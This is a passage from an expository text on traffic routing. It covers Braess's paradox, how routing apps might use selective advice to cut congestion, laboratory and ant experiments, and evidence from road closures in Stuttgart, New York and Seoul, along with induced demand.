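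*Algorithmic Information Design in Multi-Player Games* (Zhou, Nguyen and Xu, 2021) gives a small example in which a public message helps and private messages help more. Two drivers choose among three roads. One road always takes just under 12 minutes. A coin toss decides which of the other two is good and which is bad. The bad road takes 20 minutes, while the good one takes no time for a single driver and 10 minutes each if both take it.

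If both drivers know the result of the toss, both take the good road and need 20 minutes in total. If neither knows, each takes a different uncertain road, and the total is again 20 minutes. The best public message is a hint that is right 80% of the time. One driver then follows the hint and the other takes the 12-minute road, for a total of 16 minutes. But if the planner tells only one driver, that driver takes the good road alone. The other driver, knowing that the first has been told, does best on the 12-minute road, and the total is 12 minutes.

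### Keeping drivers on a slow road

In the accident example, the road with the uncertain travel time is the one that slows with traffic. In the example from Das and colleagues, the uncertain road is a highway that never slows with traffic, but construction slows it on half of all days. If we read their time unit as an hour and count only the time above a normal highway trip, construction adds 60 minutes. Taking a side road adds 20 minutes, plus 120 minutes times the share of drivers on it.

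With full information, everyone takes the highway on normal days and loses no time. On construction days, a third of the drivers move to the side road, which fills until they lose 60 minutes there too, so the detour helps nobody. At the system optimum, only a sixth would move, and they would lose 40 minutes each while everyone else would lose 60.

The app can do this by advising a random sixth of drivers to take the side road on construction days, and advising everyone else on those days and all drivers on other days to take the highway. A driver advised to take the highway puts the chance of construction at 5/11 and expects to lose 27.3 minutes there, against 29.1 on the side road, so the driver follows the advice. The average loss falls from 30 minutes to 28.3. The gain is small, but nobody loses more time on any day than under full information.

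Das and colleagues also tried the network from Braess's paradox, with worse results. With travel times scaled so that a wide road takes 45 minutes, a narrow road on an ordinary day takes 45 minutes times the share of drivers using it. On a bad day, which is equally likely, it takes 75% longer. With full information, every trip takes 90 minutes on either kind of day. If nobody used the shortcut, the average trip would take 75.9 minutes. The best private advice lowers the average only to 85.7 minutes, about 30% of the possible gain.

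The reason is the obedience condition. On ordinary days the app advises about 34% of drivers to take the old routes, though the shortcut would save them almost 8 minutes. They follow this advice only because it usually comes on bad days, when the shortcut has to be slower than the old routes. To make it slower, the app sends 23% of drivers onto the shortcut on bad days, instead of the 14% who would choose it with full information. By these figures, everyone saves 8 to 15 minutes on ordinary days and loses 3 to 7 on bad ones. Drivers gain on average, but the advice no longer leaves them at least as well off every day.

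### How much the planner needs to know

Tavafoghi and Teneketzis worked out exactly when private advice can reach the system optimum on two roads. One road in their model is safe, with a condition that everyone knows. The other is risky, and only the planner knows its condition today. Both slow down equally with traffic, by $c$ minutes when all the drivers use one of them. If $\Delta$ is the average difference between the two roads when empty and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the risky road's condition, both in minutes, the planner can reach the optimum if and only if

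$$\sigma^2 \ge 2c\,|\Delta| - \Delta^2.$$

To change what drivers do, the planner needs news important enough to overcome their existing preference. If the roads are equally fast on average, drivers have no preference and a slight hint will move them, so any uncertainty about the risky road's time is enough. If one road is 4 minutes faster on average and $c$ is 20, the risky road's time has to vary by at least 12 minutes either way.

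An analysis can consider only direct advice about routes without excluding any traffic pattern that other signals could produce. Suppose an app sends coloured symbols, and a driver takes the risky road after seeing either green or blue. That road must look best to the driver after each colour, so it would also look best if the driver knew only that the symbol was one of the two. The app could therefore send "take the risky road" in both cases and produce the same traffic. Game theorists call this the revelation principle.

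When the risky road gets worse, twice as many fully informed drivers leave it as would be best, because each ignores the delay they add on the safe road. When drivers have no information about the road, none leave. On these two roads, both mistakes add exactly the same delay on average, compared with the best split of drivers.

### Drivers who don't get the advice

Wu and Amin (2019), in *Information Design for Regulating Traffic Flows under Uncertain Network State*, ask what a city can do when only some drivers receive its messages. Their city wants to keep traffic on one route, perhaps a residential street, from exceeding a set limit, rather than to lower total travel time.

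In their example, if we read cars in thousands and times in minutes, 10,000 drivers choose between a main road and a side road. The main road takes 15 minutes plus 1 minute per thousand cars, or 3 minutes per thousand after an accident, which happens on 30% of days. The side road takes 20 minutes plus 2 minutes per thousand cars, and the city wants no more than 2,500 cars there. If nobody hears about accidents, the side road exceeds this limit by about 560 cars every day. If everybody does, so many drivers take the side road after an accident that the excess averages 750 cars over all days.

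The city does best at 400, which requires reaching only 13.3% of drivers. It tells those 1,333 drivers the truth, and after an accident all of them switch to the side road. Their trips average 24.1 minutes, compared with 25.8 for everyone else.

That advantage leads other drivers to sign up for the messages, if they can, until a quarter of all drivers are informed and the advantage is gone. To protect the side road from this larger group, the city then has to stay silent about almost half of the accidents, and all drivers average 25.8 minutes. If the city told everyone the truth, they would average 25.3 minutes, so drivers travel half a minute longer on average for the residents' benefit.

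The kind of accident also matters. In this example, the accident makes the road clog faster instead of adding a fixed delay, and telling everyone about it cuts the average trip from 26.1 minutes to 25.3.

Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar (2018), in *Value of Information in Bayesian Routing Games*, extend part of this to any network and to several apps of different quality. Drivers without an app never do better on average than drivers with one. The advantage of using a particular app shrinks or stays the same as more drivers use it, because they crowd onto the same roads.

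### More than two roads

Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como (2025), in *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games*, derive a more general condition that includes Tavafoghi and Teneketzis's as a special case. Their two-road example shows how uncertainty helps the planner. If the time unit is 20 minutes, one road takes 40 minutes when empty and the other takes 36 on average, but on any day the second road is either faster or slower than its average by the same amount. Each road takes 20 minutes longer when everyone uses it.

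The average trip takes 48 minutes with full information or none, however large this variation is. The best private advice cuts the average to 47 minutes when the variation is 12 minutes either way, and to 46.3 when it is 16. Advice does not shorten the average trip when there is no variation.

On three or more parallel roads, equal average times are no longer enough to ensure that drivers follow the advice. Ambrogio and colleagues give an example that can be pictured in terms of weather. Three roads are equally fast on average, but weather affects the second road more than the first, though less than twice as much, and doesn't affect the third. The optimum then puts more drivers on the first road in good weather, so the advice "take the first road" is a sign of good weather. But in good weather the second road is faster. Drivers can work this out, so they disobey. This can't happen if conditions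 on the three roads vary independently.

Networks whose routes share roads need a further assumption besides equal averages and independent conditions. It is enough that the optimum never takes drivers off one route because another has become slower. These theorems assume that every road slows with traffic and that the optimum uses every route every day, so they don't cover the accident example, where the short road stays empty after an accident. The answer for that example comes from the direct calculation.

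Zhou and colleagues cite a result that the price of anarchy limits how much even the best advice can cut total travel time. When delay rises in a straight line with traffic, the total without advice is at most 4/3 of the total with it. In the accident example, the ratio is 8/7. They also show that a computer can find the best advice efficiently when the number of parallel roads is fixed, and give evidence that the task becomes hard when there are many.

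### What drivers learn on the road

The examples so far treat each day separately. Suppose instead that the accident in the first example is roadworks that last two days. A driver on the long road sees half of the usual thousand cars there when the short road is clear, and all of them when it has roadworks. By the first evening, that driver therefore knows the state of the short road. Withholding this information no longer works on the second morning, and everyone needs 60 minutes again.

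Tavafoghi and Teneketzis simulated this kind of learning over two days. If drivers learn only from the advice itself, the planner loses nothing in any of their simulations. If drivers on the risky road find out its condition, the planner does worse the longer conditions last. Those drivers know more on the second day, and drivers advised to take the safe road are tempted to try the risky one to learn its condition, so the advice has to make up for what they would learn. In some cases the planner's best response is to promise to tell everyone the road's condition on the second day, which removes that temptation. If everybody can count the cars, the planner may send the same number down the risky road in different conditions on the first day, accepting a worse result so that the count doesn't reveal the road's condition before the second.

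Sometimes the app has no information about a road's condition either, and somebody has to drive there to find out. Meigs, Parise and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal dynamic information provision in traffic routing*, study advice that sends a driver to test a road. In their example, 40 drivers travel on two days. The familiar road takes 10 minutes plus 1 for each driver on it, so 50 if all of them use it. The unknown road takes either 0.9 minutes per driver or 150, and its condition is the same on both days.

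If the road has a 52% chance of being good, the tester expects the first day's trip to take about 72 minutes, 22 more than usual. Only a fast trip on the second day can make up for this. If the app tells everyone that the road is good, 26 drivers use it and the tester's second trip takes about 23 minutes. That isn't fast enough, and nobody volunteers unless the chance is at least 57%. If the app tells no one, the tester has the road alone, the second trip takes less than a minute, and a chance of 50% is enough for someone to volunteer. A planner who could give orders would send a tester even if the chance were just above 5%.

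The best advice lies in between. At a chance of 52%, the app can invite six others to join the tester on the good road, which makes the second-day average 37 minutes, compared with 48 if the tester goes alone. Inviting one more driver, the eighth on that road, would make the test not worth taking. When the road's condition keeps changing over many days, drivers on the familiar road notice that others have left and guess why. The app may then have to invite more of them to switch on later days, since they would otherwise switch without an invitation.

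### Rival apps and second phones

The obedience condition compares following the advice with ignoring it, but Das and colleagues point out that a driver can also get better information elsewhere. In the accident example, a single driver with a truthful app takes the short road on every clear day and averages 45 minutes, while everyone else averages 52.5. A rival company could win customers by selling accurate information, and once all drivers had it, they would be back at 60 minutes. Das and colleagues hope that a few large companies that deal with each other year after year might choose not to do this. They also note that an app that relies on reports from its own users is hard for a newcomer to match.

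A driver can also gain by using a second phone. On a day without an accident, each phone has an even chance of showing "short", and one such message proves there is no accident. A driver with two phones averages 48.75 minutes. Das and colleagues think this matters little, since most car travel in the United States is by people driving alone, and an app could use location data to give all phones in one car the same advice.

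### Is selective advice misdirection?

Selective advice is misdirection if misdirection means leaving a driver with a false or incomplete picture of the fastest route. On a clear day the app sends 500 people down a road that takes 60 minutes, even though its data show that the short road takes 30. Labeling the slower road "fastest route" would be lying to them.

The app does not have to lie. It can publish its rule and call the message a recommendation, and drivers who know the rule then believe nothing false. They correctly believe that there has been an accident on two out of three of the days when they hear "long". Unlike the secret shortcut, which stops working when drivers find out about it, this scheme works because they know the rule. Every driver in the example who cares only about average travel time would choose it in advance over being told the truth each day, since it saves 7.5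 minutes a day.

Some drivers care about today's journey, not just their average one. Someone on the way to a hospital, for example, may ask the app directly whether there has been an accident. If the app always answers truthfully, everyone will ask and the gain disappears. To keep the gain without lying, the app has to refuse to answer whether or not there has been an accident. If it refused only on clear days, drivers could infer from a refusal that there was no accident.

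The argument also depends on drivers knowing the rule, and few users of a real app know it. People who follow an app because they assume it always shows the fastest route may end up with the same traffic and the same average of 52.5 minutes. But they haven't weighed whether the advice is worth following, and they might feel deceived if they learned how it was made.

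## Do people in experiments choose routes as the theory predicts?

Economists test predictions about traffic by paying students to choose routes on a computer. Everyone in a group picks a route at the same moment, and the computer counts the drivers on each road and charges each participant a travel cost that depends on those counts. The group repeats this for dozens of rounds. The experimenter can open and close a road while holding the traffic and the delay functions fixed, which no city can do.

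### Eighteen drivers and a free link

*Choice of routes in congested traffic networks* (Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment on a network with the same shape as the 4,000-driver network. *Degrading network capacity may improve performance* (Gisches and Rapoport, 2010) describes it. Each of the two routes has a wide road that always costs 210 points and a narrow road that costs 10 points for every driver on it. With 18 drivers, nine take each route at equilibrium, and each driver's trip costs 300 points. Adding a free link between the routes raises the equilibrium cost to 360 points, because the link is again the best choice whatever the others do, so all 18 use it.

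Some participants played 40 rounds without the link and then 40 with it, and others did the reverse. The order made no difference. People who had played 40 rounds without the link still moved to it once it opened. Average choices slowly approached the prediction that everyone uses the link, although earnings fell sharply. Rapoport and colleagues had asked whether the paradox would weaken with experience, but it grew stronger. However, traffic counts kept fluctuating from round to round, and this variation shrank very slowly, so the theory predicts average choices better than the choices in any particular round.

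Gisches and Rapoport also cite strong support from groups of 10, 20 and 40 drivers, and weaker but still statistically significant support from several other experiments. In one of these, *Network architecture and traffic flows* (2009), Morgan, Orzen and Sefton tested Braess's paradox and a paradox from Pigou's example, in which a better road brings no lasting gain. For example, if 2,000 drivers use Pigou's roads and the short road is widened so that it takes 1,500 drivers to slow it to 60 minutes, 500 more drivers will move onto it and everyone will still need 60 minutes. In the experiment, improvements of this kind raised earnings briefly, until participants changed routes and the gain disappeared. In the Braess case, their switching increased the loss. Traffic stayed close to equilibrium, with some systematic departures that Morgan and colleagues could reproduce with a simple model of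 people who repeat choices that have paid well.

### Four routes and less feedback

With two symmetrical routes, a participant might guess the right answer from the picture. Gisches and Rapoport therefore built a harder test for 180 students in ten groups of 18. Their network has four routes, each with one road that always costs 130 points. The other road costs 20 points for every driver using it on two routes, and 10 points on the other two. At equilibrium the routes carry 3, 3, 6 and 6 drivers, and everyone pays 190 points. Adding two free links, each joining a pair of similar routes, creates two new routes. The theory predicts that all drivers will switch to these, 6 to one and 12 to the other, raising everyone's cost to 240.

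Each group played 60 rounds with the links and then 60 without them. After every round, five of the groups saw everybody's choices and costs, while the other five saw only the traffic on their own route and their own payoff. The table gives averages for the last ten rounds on each network.

| | Predicted | Full feedback | Own route only |
|---|---|---|---|
| With links: drivers on the steeper new route | 6 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
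| With links: drivers on the other new route | 12 | 10.5 | 9.9 |
| With links: drivers on the four old routes | 0 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| With links: average cost | 240 | 235.6 | 234.6 |
| Without links: average cost | 190 | 199.4 | 194.8 |

In the groups with full feedback, nearly half the drivers took one of the old routes in the first round, and about 13% did in the sixtieth. Without the links, the traffic matched the prediction almost from the start.

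The links raised the average cost by 36 points with full feedback and by 40 without it, compared with the predicted 50. Some of the shortfall arose because drivers who stayed on the old routes reduced congestion on the new ones. The rest arose because, without the links, the groups rarely split exactly as the equilibrium requires. Their average cost without the links was only slightly below the 203 expected if every driver had picked a route at random with the best possible odds.

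The stakes were small. The experimenters paid participants for 12 randomly drawn rounds at 60 points to the dollar, so the 50 points that adding the links cost each participant at equilibrium came to 83 cents per paid round. The average participant earned $15.57, plus $5 for showing up.

A group of 18 is also far smaller than a city's traffic, but that should make the paradox easier to escape, because one driver who avoids the new routes noticeably lowers other people's costs. Of the 90 participants with full feedback, 43 never took an old route in the last ten rounds, and another 17 did so at most twice. Gisches and Rapoport suspect that some of the remaining 30 were trying to lead by example, but participants weren't allowed to talk and the others didn't follow.

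### When more information helped and when it hurt

Over all 60 rounds with the links, the groups that saw only their own route earned 11.3% more than the groups with full feedback. Without the links, they earned 2.8% more. On the network with the links, people with full feedback learned sooner that the new routes were faster, so they moved sooner to the pattern of route choices that hurt everyone.

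Mak, Gisches and Rapoport (2014), in *Route vs. Segment*, tested the effect of information that arrives during the trip. Ten groups of 18 played 50 rounds on a network of eight routes, where every road slows with traffic. In half of the groups, drivers committed to a whole route at the start. In the other half, they chose one road at a time and saw at each junction where everyone else had gone. Average traffic in both conditions quickly came close to equilibrium, where each driver loses 100 points, even though there are more than three billion ways to assign 18 people to routes that produce this result.

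Total cost was 13.4% above the equilibrium level without the live counts and 11.3% above it with them, so the counts saved less than 2%. Traffic patterns did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Participants reacted to the counts when they chose their next road, and they changed routes less often between rounds, about 24 times in a session instead of 28. Most of the excess cost came from this switching, because a road that is too full in one round and too empty in the next costs more in total than one with steady traffic. Beyond reducing the switching, live information could save little in this network, because the equilibrium total is only 1.5% above the system optimum.

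In the experiment in *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, the equilibrium is also the system optimum. Six drivers chose between two roads. On the first road, each driver's travel cost was 1 point for every driver using it, and on the second it was 2 points for every driver. In equilibrium, four drivers take the first road and two take the second, and everyone's cost is 4 points, so any average above 4 comes from poor coordination. After each of 40 rounds, the computer showed the traffic counts to all six drivers, to three of them, or to none. Uninformed drivers saw only their earnings, which included a random amount that concealed the travel cost. Noussair and Qiao (2025), in *Online Appendices to Congestion Information and Efficiency*, report these average costs for the first two of the four parts of each session.

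| Who saw the traffic counts | First ten rounds | Last ten rounds | All 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.60 | 4.56 | 4.58 |
| Half of the drivers | 4.57 | 4.44 | 4.52 |
| Everybody | 4.72 | 4.34 | 4.51 |

Informing everybody raised the average cost by 2.6% in the early rounds and lowered it by 4.8% in the late ones. Over all 40 rounds the differences were not statistically significant. The learning model that Noussair and Qiao fit to the data suggests that costs were higher in the early rounds because too many informed drivers switched routes at once, the same overreaction that outdated travel times can cause.

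In the groups where only half of the drivers saw the counts, the informed drivers did slightly better. When this was the first condition the group played, they paid 4.49 points on average and the others paid 4.63. With later parts of the session included, the averages were 4.47 and 4.53, and the difference was no longer significant in one of the two statistical tests.

Information did more harm in networks where road conditions vary by chance, as the accurate morning notice about the shortcut did in theory. In *Pre-trip information and route-choice decisions with stochastic travel conditions* (2014), participants learned about conditions on two congested roads before they set out, and their travel costs rose. *An experimental study of the Online Information Paradox* looked at drivers who learn about conditions on the way and can still change route. The experimenters designed a network in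 which this should raise total travel cost, and 12 groups of 12 participants played it. Total cost rose significantly in 11 of the groups. Because they chose the network to produce the effect, the result confirms the prediction but doesn't show how often real roads meet its conditions.

### Advice that participants could ignore

*Persuade or Price?* (Lu, 2025) gave different people different advice, which none of these experiments did. Its experiment was adapted from Das and colleagues' example of a highway under construction. To keep participants' feelings about traffic out of the results, Lu replaced the roads with two boxes. Box A, the highway, gives 30 points or 10 with equal chance. Box B, the side road, gives 30 points minus 5 for each person who chooses it. Participants played in groups of five that changed every round, first for ten rounds without advice and then for ten with it.

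A group earns most if nobody chooses B when A pays 30 (the good case) and two people choose B when A pays 10 (the bad case). The computer therefore recommended A to everyone in the good case. In the bad case it recommended B to two people at random and A to the other three. Participants knew that a recommendation of B meant the bad case for certain and that a recommendation of A made the good case more likely, but they didn't know the exact odds.

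The advice meets the obedience condition. Someone who hears "A" has a 62.5% chance of being in the good case, so they expect 22.5 points from A. If everyone else obeys, choosing B would give them 25 points in the good case and 15 in the bad one, or 21.25 on average. Someone who hears "B" expects 20 points from B and would get only 10 from A.

In the experiment, 81% of those who heard "B" followed the advice, as did 73% of those who heard "A". The 73% overstates the effect of the advice, because 62% to 65% of the same participants had chosen A without any. The average number choosing B fell from 1.90 to 1.28 in the good case, where it should be zero. In the bad case it rose from 1.73 to 2.49, past the target of two.

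The published averages do not support Lu's conclusion that the advice backfired and reduced welfare. Together with the reported spread of the group totals, they imply that the average payoff rose from 19.0 points a round to 20.1, about a third of the way to the 22 points that full obedience would have brought. Payoffs rose mostly in the good case and barely changed in the bad case. Another 85 participants faced a 5-point tax on B instead of receiving advice. Their average payoff was also about 20.1 points, counting the tax money.

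Lu explains the disobedience as a clever gamble by people who heard "A" and expected everyone else's obedience to leave B uncrowded, but this gamble loses on average even if everybody else obeys. Given what the others really did, those who ignored "A" earned about 17.7 points on average from B, nearly 5 fewer than A would have given them. Some of them may have disliked the risk of getting only 10 points from A, and others may have misjudged the odds. The obedience condition holds by a small margin in theory, but a quarter of the participants still disobeyed.

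### The test that is missing

The experiments described here showed every participant the whole network and the cost of each road, so none tested what happens when only some drivers know a road exists. The uninformed drivers in Noussair and Qiao's groups lacked yesterday's traffic counts, and Lu's participants lacked the state of one option, but they all knew which options they had. The results support the equilibrium half of the argument about misdirection, that drivers who know of a shortcut will crowd onto it. They don't show whether drivers with incomplete maps would spread evenly over the remaining routes, or how soon those drivers would suspect that their maps were incomplete.

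The 18-driver network would suit such a test. If the link is missing from the maps of $m$ participants, the theory predicts a cost of $360 - 10m$ points for each informed driver and $390 - 5m$ for each misdirected one. With six people misdirected, each of them has a cost of 360 points, the same as when everybody knows about the link. With ten, each misdirected driver has a cost of 340 points and each of the eight informed drivers has a cost of 260.

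### Ants that take the shortcut

Unlike students in a laboratory, ants moving to a new nest don't compare costs and have no reason to care only about their own. When something disturbs the nest of *Diacamma indicum*, an Indian species, a few leaders find a new one and guide their nestmates there one at a time, going back after each trip for the next. In *Braess's paradox in tandem-running ants*, Das Bairagya, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026) had colonies move across a network with two routes, each with a short narrow section and a long wide one. Leaders walking in opposite directions get in each other's way on the narrow sections. A removable bridge let them combine both narrow sections into one short route.

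Eight ant colonies moved without the bridge and eight others with it. The leaders divided evenly between the two routes when there was no bridge, but mostly took the short, narrow route when there was one, and the move then took significantly longer per ant.

Das Bairagya and colleagues explain this with a model in which no ant compares travel times. A leader first wanders until it finds the nest, and it is most likely to get there by the shortest route. On each later trip, the leader has a fixed probability of repeating the route it found, and otherwise it wanders again. A probability of 0.69 fits the recorded choices, and simulated colonies with that value chose routes in proportions that did not differ significantly from the real ones.

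The springs and strings had already shown that the paradox doesn't require selfishness. The ants add a case in which living creatures with a common goal produce the paradox by habit. They are only a rough match for Braess's drivers, because their delays come from two-way traffic. The researchers also adjusted the apparatus by trial and error until it could show the effect, so the experiment doesn't show how often ants meet such a network in the wild.

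### Drivers who follow the crowd

People also tend to go where everyone else goes. Vyas, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Games with Rational and Herding Players*, model a population in which some players choose the best option and the rest copy the majority regardless of the result. The followers themselves count towards the majority, so they can keep a bad choice popular.

How following the crowd affects the paradox depends on where the crowd goes. If 3,500 drivers use the 4,000-driver network and all choose their fastest route, the shortcut lengthens every trip from 62.5 minutes to 70. Suppose instead that only 300 choose their fastest route and the other 3,200 follow the crowd through A. Before the shortcut opens, the crowd needs 77 minutes and the 300 need 48 on the route through B, an average of 74.5. If the crowd moves to the shortcut when it opens, every trip takes 70 minutes, so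 the new road shortens the average trip. If the crowd stays on the route through A, its trip takes 80 minutes and the average rises to 76.4.

Vyas and colleagues find the same pattern in their own transport example. When many drivers follow the crowd, a new link can make traffic more efficient if a planner can influence what the crowd does first, but it can do harm if nobody can. The gains are larger when there are more followers or less congestion. In one of their scenarios, the paradox also appears under a wider range of conditions than standard theory predicts. These results are mathematical and use no data on how many drivers follow a crowd. In the example above, the crowd gains from the shortcut only because its earlier routes were so poor. Its trip still takes 70 minutes, compared with the 62.5 minutes everyone would have had without the new road if routes had been well chosen.

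## Has closing a road sped up traffic in a real city?

Traffic has sped up after some road closures. Writers have long presented three of these, in Stuttgart, New York and Seoul, as real cases of Braess's paradox, but the usual accounts lack the measurements that could confirm this. Unlike participants in a laboratory, drivers in a city can respond to a closure by staying at home, taking the bus or setting out earlier, and the authorities often also change the traffic lights or bus routes.

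### Three famous closures

In the Stuttgart story, the city added a street to ease downtown traffic, congestion got worse, and traffic improved after the authorities closed the street in desperation. The story goes back to three pages in a 1969 book on graph theory by Walter Knödel, whose seminar in Münster had drawn Braess to the subject. Cohen and Kelly (1990) cited it in *A paradox of congestion in a queuing network*, and Nagurney and Nagurney (2020) retell it from there in the encyclopedia chapter *The Braess Paradox*.

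Other versions differ. According to a web page of the Virtual Center for Supernetworks at the University of Massachusetts, the city tore the road up. The writer George Szpiro describes an upgrade of the road network that brought no relief until the city closed a section. That is weaker evidence of Braess's paradox than a street that made traffic worse, because an upgrade that merely fails to help could have attracted new drivers. Szpiro also writes that the events in Stuttgart prompted Braess's research. Braess, however, recalls wanting to study Knödel's algorithm after hearing the talk, and the journal received Braess's *Über ein Paradoxon aus der Verkehrsplanung* (1968) on 28 March 1968, the year before the book came out. None of these versions gives a travel time or a traffic count.

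New York's transportation commissioner closed 42nd Street for Earth Day on 22 April 1990. The claim that this sped up traffic comes from Gina Kolata's article in the *New York Times* on 25 December 1990. As Nagurney and Nagurney summarise it, the expected historic traffic jam did not occur, traffic flow improved, and Kolata suggested Braess's paradox as a possible reason. The expected jam was a prediction, so it can't serve as a measured baseline for judging whether traffic sped up.

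The day was also unusual. The *Los Angeles Times* report *200 Million Worldwide Pay Respect to Earth* (1990) describes a Sunday when the city closed several blocks around Times Square and 17 blocks for an exhibition, while at least a million people gathered in Central Park. Forecasts of a jam may have kept other drivers away. A fair test would compare speeds on the surrounding streets with those on ordinary spring Sundays, but the accounts contain no such comparison.

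Nagurney and Nagurney trace the Seoul claim to a 2006 article by the journalist John Vidal. He reported that traffic improved in 1999, when the city closed one of its three main traffic tunnels for maintenance, and again after planners demolished the Cheonggyecheon expressway in the city centre. *Scientific American*'s *Removing Roads and Traffic Lights Speeds Urban Travel* (2009) repeats the expressway claim and quotes Anna Nagurney, who compared it to an inverse of Braess's paradox, but gives no speeds. Nagurney and Nagurney's chapter gives the size of the park that replaced the road as five miles long and 1,000 acres, which can't be right because the park would be half a kilometre wide in the middle of Seoul.

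Seoul also improved its buses during the work. Demolition began in July 2003, and the restored stream opened in October 2005. In July 2004, the city reorganised its bus routes, added bus lanes in the middle of main roads and combined bus and subway fares. A comparison of traffic before and after the demolition therefore measures the combined effect of both projects.

### Broadway with a comparison area

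New York collected much better data when it closed parts of Broadway in May 2009. Broadway crosses Manhattan's street grid diagonally, which made junctions more complicated. The city banned cars from Broadway at Times Square and Herald Square and changed signals, lanes and parking rules nearby.

The New York City Department of Transportation's *Green Light for Midtown Evaluation Report* (2010) compares taxi speeds in September and October 2008 with those a year later. It uses GPS records from 1.13 million trips in West Midtown, where the closures were, and 890,000 trips in East Midtown, where traffic should show the effects of the recession but not of the closures. The table gives average speeds in miles per hour on weekdays between 7 am and 8 pm.

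| Main direction of trip | West Midtown, 2008 | West Midtown, 2009 | Change in West Midtown | Change in East Midtown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 6.5 | 7.6 | +17% | +8% |
| South | 7.3 | 7.2 | –2% | +3% |
| East | 5.7 | 6.0 | +5% | +2% |
| West | 6.0 | 6.5 | +9% | +7% |
| All trips | 6.7 | 7.2 | +7% | +5% |

Compared with East Midtown, the gain in speed from the closures is about 2 percentage points, mostly from northbound trips. Without that comparison, the gain would seem to be 7%. Drivers had used the closed part of Broadway at Times Square to go south, and southbound trips became slower. In Braess's paradox, those drivers should have gained from the closure.

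The northbound gain has a simpler explanation. Once the signals at Herald Square no longer had to serve Broadway, Sixth Avenue got 66% more green time. Roads that share a set of signals take green time from each other, even if drivers never choose between them.

The department's survey cars also made 5,723 timed runs in West Midtown in March and in the autumn of 2009. In these surveys, northbound trips took 5% less time and southbound trips 1% more. Crosstown trips took 13% longer in both directions, whereas the taxi records had shown them getting faster. The department trusts the taxi records more, because the surveys concentrated on the crosstown streets likely to be worst affected and gave quiet and busy streets equal weight. It adds that most of the changes are smaller than the normal day-to-day variation in speed.

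Traffic counts show that the number of drivers did not stay fixed either. At 44th Street, Broadway had carried 1,389 vehicles an hour. After the closure, Seventh, Eleventh and Twelfth Avenues together gained 818, while Fifth and Ninth lost 135. About 700 vehicles an hour, half of Broadway's former traffic, were missing from the avenues the department counted. The department suspects that some southbound drivers moved to avenues further east. Taxis and hired cars also rose from 57% to 65% of the traffic entering Times Square, which suggests that private drivers avoided the square.

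### Traffic that disappears

Some traffic often disappears after a road closes. A British study published in 1998 by Sally Cairns, Carmen Hass-Klau and Phil Goodwin collected about 60 cases in which a city had reduced the space for cars or a disaster had closed a road. Traffic on the affected roads fell by 41% on average. Less than half of that traffic moved to other roads, so about a quarter of the original traffic had disappeared. In 2002, Cairns, Goodwin and Stephen Atkins added further cases in *Disappearing Traffic? The Story So Far* and reached the same general conclusion. The results varied widely, and in half of the 2002 cases the fall was less than about 11%.

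People had changed their travel in between 15 and 20 ways, such as sharing a car, going somewhere else, combining errands or travelling less often. The largest falls in traffic followed the creation of big pedestrian zones in German town centres, and the smallest followed short closures with good alternative routes. Traffic rose in a few towns, notably where the authorities had opened a bypass at the same time. These averages come from the places researchers happened to study, so they can't predict what will happen in another town.

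Disappearing traffic can explain why a closure doesn't cause the expected jam, but it cannot easily explain why the drivers who lost a road would arrive sooner. If people give up a trip only because driving has become slower, that drive must stay slower, or they would start making it again. However, drivers who shared other streets with them can have faster trips, which can make a closure look like Braess's paradox.

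Suppose 2,000 drivers use a central street that takes one minute for every 100 of them, so each spends 20 minutes there. Of these drivers, 500 reach the street by an avenue. The city closes the avenue, and the detour adds 5 minutes. If 150 of the 500 give up the trip, the central street takes 18.5 minutes. The other 1,500 drivers save 1.5 minutes each, and the 350 who take the detour need 3.5 minutes more than before. The average trip falls to 19.4 minutes. A survey of the central street alone would show faster traffic, even though the drivers who used the avenue now either take longer or no longer make the trip.

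Closing a road to some drivers can also help others without delaying anyone. Braess's slides describe an old German town with a short, narrow road through the centre and a longer bypass that traffic doesn't slow. By day, about a tenth of the through traffic would be enough to congest the town road, so at equilibrium through drivers who use it take as long as they would on the bypass. Banning them from the town doesn't lengthen their trips, and it frees the road for residents. This is Pigou's example with residents added, so improving the town road doesn't help, and the ban helps even without a shortcut between two routes.

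### Roads that fill up again

A new road can relieve congestion less than expected because it attracts extra driving, an effect called induced demand. The effect is hard to measure because planners build roads where they expect traffic to grow, so driving might have risen without the road. In *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (2011), the economists Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner addressed this problem by using a 1947 plan for the interstate network, the railway lines of 1898 and the routes of early explorers. All three influenced where American highways went but shouldn't otherwise affect how much people drive today.

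Duranton and Turner estimated that 10% more lane-kilometres of interstate highway in a metropolitan area lead to about 10% more vehicle-kilometres on those highways, so traffic per lane and congestion stay about the same. Most of the new traffic came from residents who drove more, from trucks and from people who moved to the area, and little came from other roads.

Studies of individual highways give less uniform results. In 2002 Patricia Mokhtarian and colleagues paired 18 widened stretches of California highway with similar unwidened ones and found that traffic grew at practically the same rate on both over 21 years. Robert Cervero estimated that traffic absorbs about 80% of the capacity added by a California freeway expansion within six to eight years, but that outside causes such as population and income growth account for half of that.

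Braess's paradox can occur without extra drivers, but it is harder to distinguish from induced demand when a slower road also discourages driving. Nagurney and Nagurney mention an example that Hallefjord and colleagues constructed in 1994, in which a new road lengthens trips and total traffic falls. A rise in traffic after a road opens suggests induced demand, but a fall in traffic together with longer trips would be hard to explain that way and a better sign of Braess's paradox.

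### When a wider road makes the train worse

A wider road can also slow everyone down by taking passengers away from public transport. This is the Downs-Thomson paradox, named after the economist Anthony Downs and the transport planner Michael Thomson.

Suppose 10,000 commuters choose between a road and a railway. Driving takes 20 minutes plus 1 minute for every 200 drivers. The train takes 58 minutes minus 1 minute for every 500 passengers, because a busier line runs more trains, which shortens the wait. At equilibrium, 6,000 people drive, 4,000 take the train, and every trip takes 50 minutes.

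The authorities now widen the road, so that it slows by only 1 minute for every 250 drivers. The drive at first takes the 6,000 drivers 44 minutes, 6 less than the train, so train passengers start to switch. Every 500 who switch add 2 minutes to the drive and, because the railway cuts its service, 1 minute to the train journey. The gap therefore shrinks by 1 minute for every 500 who switch, and it disappears after 3,000 have switched. At that point 9,000 people drive, 1,000 take the train, and everyone needs 56 minutes instead of 50.

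The effect of widening the road depends largely on how the railway responds. If it kept running the same trains, so that the train journey always took 50 minutes, 1,500 passengers would switch to the wider road and everyone would still need 50 minutes.

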